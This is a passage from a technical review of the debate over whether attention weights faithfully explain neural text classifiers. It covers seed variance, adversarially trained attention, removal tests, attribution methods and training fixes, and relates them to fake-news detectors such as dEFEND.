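A model's parameters start as random numbers that depend on a seed, so two training runs on the same data with different seeds can end with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that nobody can call a set of attention weights unusually different without knowing how much the weights vary with the seed alone. They trained eight models with different seeds and compared their attention weights with those of the original model, using the same divergence measure as Jain and Wallace.

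Across random seeds, the attention weights stayed surprisingly similar on SST but varied widely on hospital notes without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are therefore weaker evidence of manipulation.

The same result could also worry an editor. If eight equally good classifiers highlight different sentences in an article, the sentence she sees depends partly on the random seed used in training. Jain and Wiegreffe similarly list high variation between seeds in their talk as a possible reason not to use the weights as faithful explanations.

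Neither reading is conclusive, because the eight models may have learned to rely on different things. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute part of the dispute to the two sides' different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations should also be similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models reason the same way if they make the same predictions.

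False-content classifiers could easily break that last assumption. If every article from one website contains a lurid sentence, a classifier that has learned the website's name and one that has learned lurid language will agree on all of those articles, but faithful attention maps for the two would differ. Such differences show only that a map describes the particular trained model and not the article, which is still useful for an editor to know.

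The test would be practical for a detector like dEFEND, which trains on about 311 PolitiFact stories per split. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that their whole study took about 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on a single graphics processor. A developer could retrain dEFEND eight times and check whether the comment about the president's powers always ranks first for the Iran-deal story.

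### A whole model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, which they call an adversary, to give nearly the same outputs as the original while attending to different words. For each text, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln\frac{\alpha_{a,i}}{\alpha_{b,i}}$$

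where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original. The first term grows as the outputs move apart. The second rewards the adversary for weights that differ from the original's, and unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence it has no upper limit. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. At $\lambda = 0.001$, an increase of 5 in KL makes up for an increase of 0.005 in the difference between the outputs.

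The trained adversary has to use the same parameters for every text, so it has much less freedom than a search on one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate this with a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The per-text search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

The adversaries' weights were nevertheless far from the original ones. Each table cell gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights, which can't exceed 0.69, followed by the adversary's F1 score. The middle column shows the best-scoring adversaries with a divergence above 0.4. The last column shows the better F1 score where two settings tied.

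| Data | No reward for different weights ($\lambda = 0$) | Best adversary above 0.4 | Most different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.043; 0.906 | 0.405; 0.906 | 0.691; 0.888 |
| SST | 0.075; 0.816 | 0.514; 0.823 | 0.653; 0.811 |
| Anemia | 0.056; 0.936 | 0.481; 0.942 | 0.693; 0.872 |
| Diabetes | 0.098; 0.779 | 0.409; 0.775 | 0.693; 0.645 |

On the IMDb reviews, a complete model can put its attention almost entirely on different words from the original model and lose only 0.018 in F1, still scoring above the 0.879 of the model with equal weights. Outputs for individual reviews also stay close to the original's, differing on average by 0.014 for the adversary in the middle column, compared with 0.011 when there is no reward for different weights.

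Diabetes is again the exception. With the weights that differ most from the original ones, F1 falls by 0.134, to well below the 0.706 that equal weights achieved. Wiegreffe and Pinter expected attention to be hardest to manipulate on notes that indicate diabetes, and their results for each class confirm this.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the per-text search considerably exaggerated how easy it is. Both conclusions seem fair. For film reviews, however, their experiment strengthens Jain and Wallace's case, because nobody can dismiss these weights as detached from a trained model. They say the results should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

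### Giving the weights to a model that reads single words

The remaining test is the most original and provides the best evidence in attention's favour. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that one model had computed for each text and gave them to a simpler model, which processes each word without information about its neighbours. The simpler model couldn't change these weights in training or testing. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

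| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by the adversary ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were more useful than equal weights on all four datasets, and more useful than the weights the simpler model learned. The improvement was largest for diabetes, probably because the notes average 1,858 words. At that length, equal weighting gives each word a weight of about 0.0005, so a few informative words have almost no influence.

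On three datasets, the adversary's weights were much less useful than the original ones, but on anemia they did as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the adversary's smaller divergence from the original on anemia, 0.58 against more than 0.61 on the others. That gap looks too small to explain why F1 was 0.932 on anemia but only 0.700 on IMDb. They also suggest that a few indicative words in the notes are hard to replace, which is more convincing.

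These results are good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words, at least for these tasks, but they don't establish that the recurrent model relied on those words. The classifier described earlier labels one website's articles false because of the name in the by-line, while its map highlights the most lurid sentence. If lurid sentences are common in false articles and rare in true ones, a second model given those weights will predict the labels well. The map would then pass the test even though it is wrong about what the first classifier relied on.

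The weights themselves can also carry information about the label, because the model that computed them had processed the whole text. Suppose that model puts its weight on a full stop in every false article and on a comma in every true one. The simpler model would soon learn that full stops mean "false", although punctuation has nothing to do with truth. Bibal and colleagues describe a related finding by Bai and colleagues (2021) that when every document contains the same added meaningless tokens, attention can settle on one of them for positive documents and another for negative ones.

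The adversary's results support a stronger warning than Wiegreffe and Pinter give. They suggest that its weights deprive the model of some understanding of the data. Yet on IMDb the adversary had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, while the simpler model reached only 0.700 using the adversary's weights. On SST the figures were 0.815 and 0.592, and a program that called every sentence positive would have scored about 0.67. Since the words the adversary highlights are poor evidence by themselves, its recurrent encoder most likely carried information from other words to the highlighted positions. If so, the adversary is a complete, accurate model whose attention map does not show the words it depends on.

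The results in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) fit this reading. The researchers averaged over many texts to estimate how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and a scoring function like the one Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, higher-ranked vectors tended to carry more information, even when the researchers had trained the weights adversarially. So attention weights can be high on informative vectors even when the words displayed at those positions are uninformative.

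Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking became unreliable when weights were nearly equal. This is a reason for caution about dEFEND's ranking of comments on the Iran-deal story, where the question about graft barely outranks a stray fragment. They think the test with the simpler model weakens the claim that attention is not explanation, but does not show that attention is explanation.

Both sides of the original dispute later accepted a similar distinction in a paper by all four researchers, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020). They use one model's attention weights or gradients to select part of a text, then train a second model on the selection alone. The selection is a faithful explanation for the second model, because that model had no other text to use. They note that the scores used to make the selection need not show what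 informed the first model's prediction. They also call it misleading to display attention as a heatmap over words when the encoder has mixed information from different words.

### Where the debate stood afterwards

The participants' views moved closer together. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that nobody can say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both search procedures had found alternative weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They said that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, namely that it is necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate and useful outside its original context. They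 also said that faithfulness is difficult to evaluate because there is no ground truth, so researchers have to persuade their readers that such conditions are meaningful.

Bibal and colleagues came to no general verdict either. They found that researchers in different areas often didn't cite each other, and that most drew conclusions from one or two tasks of their own choosing, using different encoders and word embeddings. They consider how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed that attention maps can be made to misrepresent what a model uses. According to a later survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate was unlikely to be resolved soon. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of attention, found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

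The survey's most relevant result for co-attention comes from Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who compared tasks with one and two input texts. Bibal and colleagues report that attention over a single text works much like a gate for information, and that its weights don't explain the model's reasoning. When the task depends on a second text, as in translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, altering the learned weights makes performance much worse, and attention appears to correlate with measures of importance.

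This favours detectors that compare an article with its comments. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, attention correlated with gradients about as weakly on sentence pairs as on film reviews.

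## Serrano and Smith on removing the items with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights one at a time and then in order of size, whereas Jain and Wallace had shuffled all of a text's weights. Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, so the results apply only by analogy to classifiers that label content as false. But one of the designs they tested is almost the same as dEFEND's article encoder.

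### Setting one weight to zero

Serrano and Smith first run the model normally on the whole text. They then set one item's attention weight to zero, divide the other weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again, and rerun only the classification layer, which turns the weighted sum of the items' vectors into label probabilities. The encoder doesn't run again, so the vectors of the other items don't change.

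In the three-sentence article, zeroing sentence 1 leaves weights of 0.245 and 0.090, which become 0.731 and 0.269 after rescaling. The probability of "false" rises to 0.87, as in the earlier leave-one-out calculation. Without rescaling, it would fall from 0.67 to 0.66, and sentence 1 would look almost irrelevant. Serrano and Smith rescale because the mixed vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training, and the model's response to it might be unrepresentative.

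They describe this as the lowest standard of interpretability one might expect of attention. An attention map presents some sentences or words as important, but the test measures only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer receives. Suppose a recurrent encoder has carried a website's name from the by-line into the vectors of later sentences. Zeroing the by-line's weight does not remove the name's influence on those vectors, so the label may stay the same even if the name determined it. Weights could therefore pass the test and still mislead an editor about the text, while weights that failed it would not show even which vectors mattered.

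### The top sentence against a random one

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, using six designs on four datasets. Half the models are hierarchical attention networks (called HAN in the comparison with dEFEND), which apply attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences. The other half apply a single attention layer to all the words. The tests always use the last attention layer.

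For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest weight, restored it, and then removed another item at random. Removing the top item nearly always changed the label probabilities more. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights. But removing many of the top items had hardly more effect than removing the random one, even when their weight was higher by 0.4.

The table shows the percentage of test texts for which the removals caused a decision flip in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders. It excludes texts with only one sentence.

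| Data | Labels | Sentences per text | Only the top sentence flips the label | Only the random one does | Each does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers topics | 10 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 10 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flips the label, it is usually the removal of the top sentence, by a factor of about three on Amazon and nearly nine on IMDB. The weights therefore carry some information about importance. Yet removing the top sentence flips the label in only 9% to 14% of texts, which Serrano and Smith find startling because most of these texts have ten sentences or fewer.

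Serrano and Smith also give an explanation that does not count against attention weights. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic. Suppose two sentences of an article make the same false claim, each with a weight of 0.45 and a $\theta \cdot h$ of 3, while a third has a weight of 0.10 and a $\theta \cdot h$ of −1. The probability of "false" is 0.93. Removing either of the first two only lowers it to 0.91, but removing both lowers it to 0.27 and flips the label. The attention map correctly gives both sentences high weights, but a test that removes one item at a time would count it as a failure.

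### Removing items until the label changes

To allow for such cases, Serrano and Smith removed items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal flips the decision, but they thought searching every combination would take too much computation. It certainly would for texts with hundreds of words, but the search seems feasible when the items are sentences, because a ten-sentence article has only 1,023 combinations to try and each requires only a rerun of the last layer.

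Serrano and Smith compared the attention ranking with three others. One was random, one ordered items from highest to lowest by the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one used that gradient multiplied by the weight itself. Jain and Wallace had used the size of the gradient with respect to each word, which drops the sign. Serrano and Smith kept the sign, so items that count against the decision go to the bottom of the ranking.

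In the three-sentence article, the values are:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Gradient | Gradient × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.663 | 0.162 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −0.221 | −0.020 |

Both gradient rankings put sentence 2 first, and removing it alone flips the label. The attention ranking puts sentence 1 first, and the label flips only after sentence 2 is also removed.

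Removing items by attention weight often flipped the decision after fewer removals than removing them at random, but it often took far more removals than either gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Redundancy can't explain this gap, because the repeated evidence in a text is the same for both rankings. Part of the gap may arise because the attention ranking also removes items that oppose the decision, which delays the flip. Someone reading an attention map also can't tell from the weights whether an item supports or opposes the decision.

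The rankings also differ near the top, where people look. For most models, the items removed to flip the decision held about 0.25 less of the original attention when they were removed in order of the gradient rankings than in order of attention. An appendix compares the single top items. According to its text, the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 models, but its tables show fewer flips in ten models and more in 14. The result varied with the model's design. The gradient's top sentence flipped more decisions in 11 of the 12 hierarchical models, while attention's top word flipped more in nine of the 12 models with attention on single words. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight did better than attention alone in all 24 models, so the weights are useful as one factor in a measure of importance even where they are a poor measure by themselves.

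Many flips came very late under every ranking. In some models, the median text kept its label until all or nearly all of its items were removed. If the label had not changed when only one item was left, Serrano and Smith replaced the mixed vector with zeros, and they excluded texts whose label still did not change. A flip at this final step shows only that the model gives an empty input a different label, so it is not evidence that the last item mattered.

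Serrano and Smith conclude from the late flips that the items with high weights are often not the reason for the decision. The flips support only the weaker claim that the model could reach the same decision without those items. In the article that makes its false claim twice, each sentence is a reason for the label even though the model doesn't need both. In their abstract, Serrano and Smith more cautiously call attention a noisy predictor of importance that is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". The result is still useful to editors, because deleting a highlighted sentence probably won't change the label.

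### How the encoder affects the result

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders copy the decisive signal from a few words into the vectors of many others. To check, they compared recurrent encoders, which can carry information across the whole sequence, with convolutional encoders, which combine each item with at most two neighbours on either side, and with models that had no encoder.

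In the models with attention on single words, the decision flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, even the least efficient ranking required removing more than half the words in only 12.4% of Amazon reviews. Attention also predicted importance about as well as the gradient in these models, and sometimes better, although ranking by gradient times attention weight still often flipped the decision with fewer removals.

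The effect was much weaker for hierarchical models with convolutional encoders, probably because a text has so few sentences that the two neighbours on either side of a sentence cover most of it. Removing the encoder made a clear difference. The table compares hierarchical models with and without an encoder, again in percentages.

| Data | Flips with a recurrent encoder, top / random sentence | Flips without an encoder, top / random sentence | Accuracy with / without |
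|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 / 1.8 | 20.7 / 6.2 | 74.6 / 73.1 |
| IMDB | 14.4 / 3.6 | 41.4 / 9.9 | 50.3 / 46.1 |
| Amazon | 10.3 / 5.4 | 39.6 / 19.8 | 56.9 / 51.2 |
| Yelp | 10.4 / 3.4 | 26.4 / 13.6 | 63.0 / 58.6 |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changes far more decisions when no encoder mixes information between sentences, but so does removing a random sentence. On Amazon, removing the top sentence changes about twice as many decisions as removing a random one, with or without the encoder. On Yelp, this relative difference shrinks without the encoder. Much of the increase is therefore a general loss of stability, which Serrano and Smith also note. The models without an encoder are easier to explain in the sense that single sentences matter more, but they are 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate on these datasets.

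### How closely this resembles dEFEND

dEFEND encodes an article as the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders do, first within each sentence and then across the sentences. Shu and colleagues also used a linear layer with a softmax to compute the label, as Serrano and Smith did. dEFEND's sentence weights therefore multiply the same kind of vector as the weights in these experiments, and there is good reason to expect the same spreading of information between sentences. This makes the study closer evidence about dEFEND's sentence ranking than most work on attention.

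dEFEND differs from the hierarchical models in the layer that computes the weights. In the hierarchical models, a sentence's score depends on its own vector and a learned vector that is the same for every text, whereas in dEFEND it also depends on the comments. The comment summary could also make flips rarer, for the same reason it would complicate a shuffling test.

The number of labels also affects how often decisions flip. A ten-class model can change its decision by moving from eight stars to nine, and the IMDB model was right about only half the reviews, so many of its decisions were probably close. A false-content classifier with two labels has no such neighbouring labels, so its decisions might flip even less often, and a low flip rate would be weaker evidence against its weights. Serrano and Smith name their focus on the label the model chose as a limitation, since an item could matter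 by pushing the model towards a different label.

The encoderless results fit the earlier guess that dEFEND's comment weights are more informative than its sentence weights, but they don't test it, because every model had a single input.

### Removing the most-attended sentences from court cases

In a later study, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case. Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained language model, turns each sentence of the case description into a vector separately, so no vector includes information from the other sentences. Each law has three attention heads, which are independent sets of weights over the sentences. The explanation for a predicted law is the highest-weighted sentence from each head, at most three in total because heads can share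 the same top sentence.

Pawar and colleagues checked whether the model still predicted the law after they deleted those sentences, and again when they gave it only those sentences. The encoder treats each sentence separately and the model ignores their order, so deleting a sentence has practically the same effect as setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The lowest standard and the editor's question are therefore almost the same here.

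| Cases | Possible laws | Sentences per case | Prediction lost without the top sentences | Prediction kept with only those sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts | 100 | 57.1 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 10 | 71.7 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

For the Indian cases, removing about a twentieth of an average description or less eliminated 43% of the predictions. This is a much larger effect than the 9% to 14% that Serrano and Smith found with recurrent encoders, even though the sentence they removed was one of only four to 16. The comparison is loose because Pawar and colleagues removed up to three sentences and each law is a separate yes-or-no decision. More than half the laws their model predicted were wrong, so many of those decisions may have been close enough to flip easily.

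The European cases illustrate redundancy. 90% of the predictions stay the same when the model is given only the top sentences, and 88% stay the same when those sentences are removed. Pawar and colleagues suggest that this happens because the descriptions are longer and repeat content.

Pawar and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences for either result. The model might have kept many of its predictions with three random sentences too. There are only ten possible laws, so any few sentences about a prison could be enough to suggest the article on inhuman treatment. The 43% is more persuasive because three random sentences out of 57 seem unlikely to matter so often, but that is also a guess without the comparison.

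Some case descriptions named the section of law that the model had to predict, so Pawar and colleagues masked all numbers before training. Without the mask, the top sentence might have been the one that revealed the answer. Deleting that sentence would have confirmed that the explanation was faithful, but the explanation would have been useless to a lawyer. In classifiers that label content as false, a website's name in a by-line can reveal the label in the same way.

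### Should developers use attribution methods instead?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should repair or defend attention as a measure of importance when other methods exist for that purpose. These input-attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, score each input item by its effect on the output. They include gradients, erasure, and methods that pass the output score back through the network layer by layer and divide it among the inputs.

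Bastings and Filippova see no case for using attention when the goal is to find which words mattered most to a prediction and the user is a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one. Most papers in the debate have this goal and imply this user. An attention weight describes one point in the computation, after the encoder may already have mixed the inputs, while attribution methods typically follow the whole path from the input words to the output. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

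They also separate sensitivity from saliency. The size of a gradient measures only sensitivity, while multiplying the gradient by the input itself estimates how much the input contributed. For word $i$ with embedding $x_i$, and a model output $f_c$ for label $c$, the two scores are

$$\text{sensitivity: } \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{saliency: } \nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i$$

Serrano and Smith multiply the gradient by the attention weight, which applies the same logic one layer later. In the three-sentence article, sentence 3 has a sizeable gradient of −0.221, but its low attention weight reduces its contribution to −0.020.

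Bastings and Filippova point out that convenience is a weak argument for attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. Erasure needs one run for each item plus one for the original. An article with 20 sentences and 217 comments, the average for dEFEND's PolitiFact stories, needs 238 runs, which is practical when someone disputes a label.

Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention may be useful for other users or goals, and cite a study by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. Developers of false-content classifiers might claim this exception, since their attention maps are for readers and fact-checkers. The exception would cover a fact-checker who wants leads, but not an editor who asks whether an article would have passed the classifier without a particular sentence,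 because she needs a faithful answer as much as a developer does.

The recommendation is less secure for detectors with two inputs. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that findings from single-text classification may not hold where attention is a crucial component. They also acknowledge that some attribution methods are unreliable, that erasure can produce inputs unlike the training data, and that a list of separate scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. Such a list would not show that a comment matters only because it disputes a particular sentence. Neely and colleagues later found that five attribution methods agreed only weakly on pairs of texts, so a developer who gives up attention maps still has to decide which method to trust.

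## Models trained to make attention weights track importance

Serrano and Smith made individual sentences matter more by removing the encoder, but the models became less accurate. Other researchers have kept the encoder and changed the training so that a high weight on a word is more likely to mean the word mattered. They used film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, news topics, hospital notes and opinions quoted in the press. None of their experiments used co-attention or labels for false content, so the results apply to false-content classifiers only by analogy.

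### How loosely a vector is tied to its word

Tutek and Šnajder measured how far a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence for a label across a text. They computed the probability a model would give the correct label if all its attention were on one position in the text, and averaged this over all positions. If only a few positions held the evidence, most would give a probability near 0.5. On AG News the average was 0.89, so a typical position was almost enough to determine the label by itself. On SST, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, the average was 0.71.

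*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) uses conicity to measure how similar a text's vectors are to each other. Conicity is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors, so it equals 1 when they all point the same way. It was 0.69 for IMDB reviews, compared with 0.08 for random directions. This similarity helps explain why shuffling the attention weights often changes the prediction so little.

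Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether forcing most attention weights to zero gives a clearer explanation. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can give an item a weight of exactly zero. They also measured how evenly the input words influence each vector, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has the same influence). With a recurrent encoder on SST, the score was 0.93 with softmax and 0.91 with sparsemax, so a map with three highlighted words could still depend on the whole sentence. On IMDB, making the weights sparser lowered their correlation with the importance of the input words.

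### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways to preserve the word in its vector. The simplest is to append the word's embedding $e_t$ to the encoder's vector $h_t$, or to add the two together. A method called tying instead adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

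where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their last method gives the encoder a second task. It hides 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them from the rest of the text.

They then permuted the trained weights, as Jain and Wallace had done, and recorded the loss in F1. Each cell gives the F1 score in percent with the model's own weights, followed by the points lost after permutation. Additive attention uses the scoring function from Bahdanau and colleagues, and dot-product attention scores a vector by taking its dot product with a learned vector.

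| Data and attention | Ordinary model | Embedding appended | Tying | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, additive | 84.2; 5.0 | 83.7; 4.7 | 83.5; 18.0 | 82.8; 15.6 |
| SST, dot-product | 84.3; 6.5 | 84.1; 7.4 | 83.5; 20.0 | 82.7; 5.4 |
| AG News, additive | 95.9; 3.9 | 95.9; 2.6 | 95.0; 14.6 | 95.2; 6.6 |
| AG News, dot-product | 95.9; 3.8 | 96.1; 3.0 | 95.4; 12.2 | 95.4; 5.3 |
| IMDB, additive | 88.3; 13.4 | 88.3; 14.0 | 87.1; 43.3 | 87.5; 26.5 |
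| IMDB, dot-product | 88.2; 22.9 | 87.9; 20.8 | 87.2; 45.3 | 87.8; 18.5 |

Tying has by far the most consistent effect, and it lowers F1 by at most 1.7 points on the five datasets with reported scores. The scores exclude a sixth dataset, the diabetes notes, because every change to the weights there brought F1 down to 0. The hidden-word task lowers F1 by up to 2.7 points. With dot-product attention on SST and IMDB, it also made the model slightly less sensitive to permutation, possibly because predicting a hidden word from its neighbours also rewards the encoder for mixing information between positions.

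Appending the embedding barely changed the sensitivity, and Tutek and Šnajder report that adding it gave similar results. But adding it preserved more information about common words on SST than tying did. So besides each vector containing its word, the vectors of neutral words must stop carrying the evidence for the label, which tying does better. On AG News, tying lowered the average probability obtained from a single position from 0.89 to 0.62.

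The largest losses are less severe than they look. On hospital notes about anemia, the tied model with dot-product attention fell from an F1 of 91.0 to 0 when its attention weights were equal. A classifier gets an F1 of 0 if it never correctly predicts the positive class, but it can still label every text in the other class correctly.

Tutek and Šnajder argue that this sensitivity helps interpretability because fewer alternative sets of weights give the same prediction. That is an improvement, but sensitive weights can still rank items wrongly. In the three-sentence article, for example, the sentence with the highest weight contributes little to the score. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is "by no means foolproof".

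Mohankumar and colleagues addressed the same problem by adding conicity to the training loss to push a text's vectors apart. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell most on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. When they repeated Serrano and Smith's cumulative removal test in order of attention weight, decisions flipped much sooner than in the ordinary model. This is better evidence than a permutation test because it checks whether the highest weights are on the vectors that the decision needs.

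### Scaling the weights with a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder alone and add another number to the weighted sum:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i} h_i$$

The score $s_{x_i}$ depends only on which word is at position $i$, so "waste" has the same score in every review. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the elements of the result. The idea comes from older classifiers that learn a single weight per word and are easy to interpret. A second version learns a separate number for each element of the embedding, and a third applies a small convolution to the embedding.

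Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention weight, by the gradient with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. They tested these rankings by deleting words from the text itself, whereas Serrano and Smith had only set attention weights to zero. One measure was the share of texts whose label flipped when the top-ranked word was deleted. The other was the share of words they had to delete, in order of rank, before the label flipped.

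The table gives results for the simplest version, averaged over five datasets and two kinds of attention. Each cell shows the percentage first without the word scores, then with them.

| Encoder | Flips, top word by attention | Flips, top word by gradient × attention | Words deleted, by attention | Words deleted, by gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (a pre-trained language model) | 4.8 → 6.2 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 59 → 46 | 52 → 29 |
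| LSTM | 6.2 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 12.8 | 56 → 48 | 44 → 20 |
| GRU | 6.2 → 5.7 | 8.3 → 14.2 | 57 → 45 | 43 → 16 |
| Convolutional | 9.3 → 6.2 | 13.9 → 14.7 | 45 → 47 | 27 → 16 |
| Word by word | 8.0 → 6.0 | 13.7 → 14.6 | 41 → 43 | 17 → 15 |

The product ranking improves with every encoder, most of all with the recurrent ones. But an attention map shows only the attention weights, and with four of the five encoders, the word with the highest weight now flips fewer decisions than before.

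This may be because the equation now multiplies a word's vector by $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, and $s_{x_i}$ can be large, tiny or negative. Suppose "was" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.1, while "waste" has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 3. Their multipliers are 0.05 and 0.6, but the map still highlights "was". The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the word's score, so the product ranking takes it into account. A developer who adopts this method should therefore display the product instead of the attention weights. This fits Bastings and Filippova's objection to improving attention as an explanation, since the better ranking already relies on a gradient.

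Some of the gain probably comes from a change in the model rather than from a better explanation of it. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that three other methods (word omission and two based on gradients) also usually needed fewer deletions on models with word scores. When they claim to outperform those methods in 40 of 50 cases, they compare the product ranking on the new models with the other rankings on the original ones. That comparison would favor a model whose predictions are easier to flip.

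The simplest version never lowered F1 by more than 0.02 and sometimes raised it. The version with a number for each element of the embedding is riskier. With one kind of attention, it lowered BERT's F1 on SST from 0.91 to 0.85.

### Training the weights on human annotations

If people can mark the words that justify a label, a developer can train the attention weights to fall on those words. Zhong, Shao and McKeown did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. Their model predicts how one person or thing in a sentence feels about another, or affects it. In "I respect my collaborator", the annotators would mark "respect". The target weights $A$ are equal across the marked words and zero elsewhere, and training reduces

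$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\hat{A})$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the model's attention, the first term penalises wrong labels, and the second grows as the model's attention departs from the annotations. If a pair has no relation, the target is equal weights on every word.

This training takes annotators' time but does not reduce accuracy. When the model only had to choose the kind of relation, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of sentences annotated for opinion, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, which covers good and bad effects. About 100 annotated examples were enough for a gain of around 2.5 points.

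To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn and found the one that most reduced the model's confidence in its prediction when masked. Their first measure, "probes-needed", is the number of words a reader would have to check, from the highest attention weight down, to reach that word. Their second, "mass-needed", is the total attention on the words ranked above it. If four words have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third matters most, probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.7.

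On GFBF, training made the weights much more faithful by this test. For correct predictions, the number of probes fell from 8.46 to 2.02. On MPQA, faithfulness was poor after training, with the weights needing 16.98 probes and a mass of 0.688. The study gives no such figures for MPQA before training, so it is unclear whether training made the weights less faithful.

Crowd workers nevertheless judged the trained MPQA maps a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the untrained ones, and preferred the trained map more often when they compared the two. The researchers had selected only sentences that both models labelled correctly with more than 50% confidence. A worker who sees an opinion word highlighted beside a correct label has good reason to approve, even if masking another word would have changed the prediction more.

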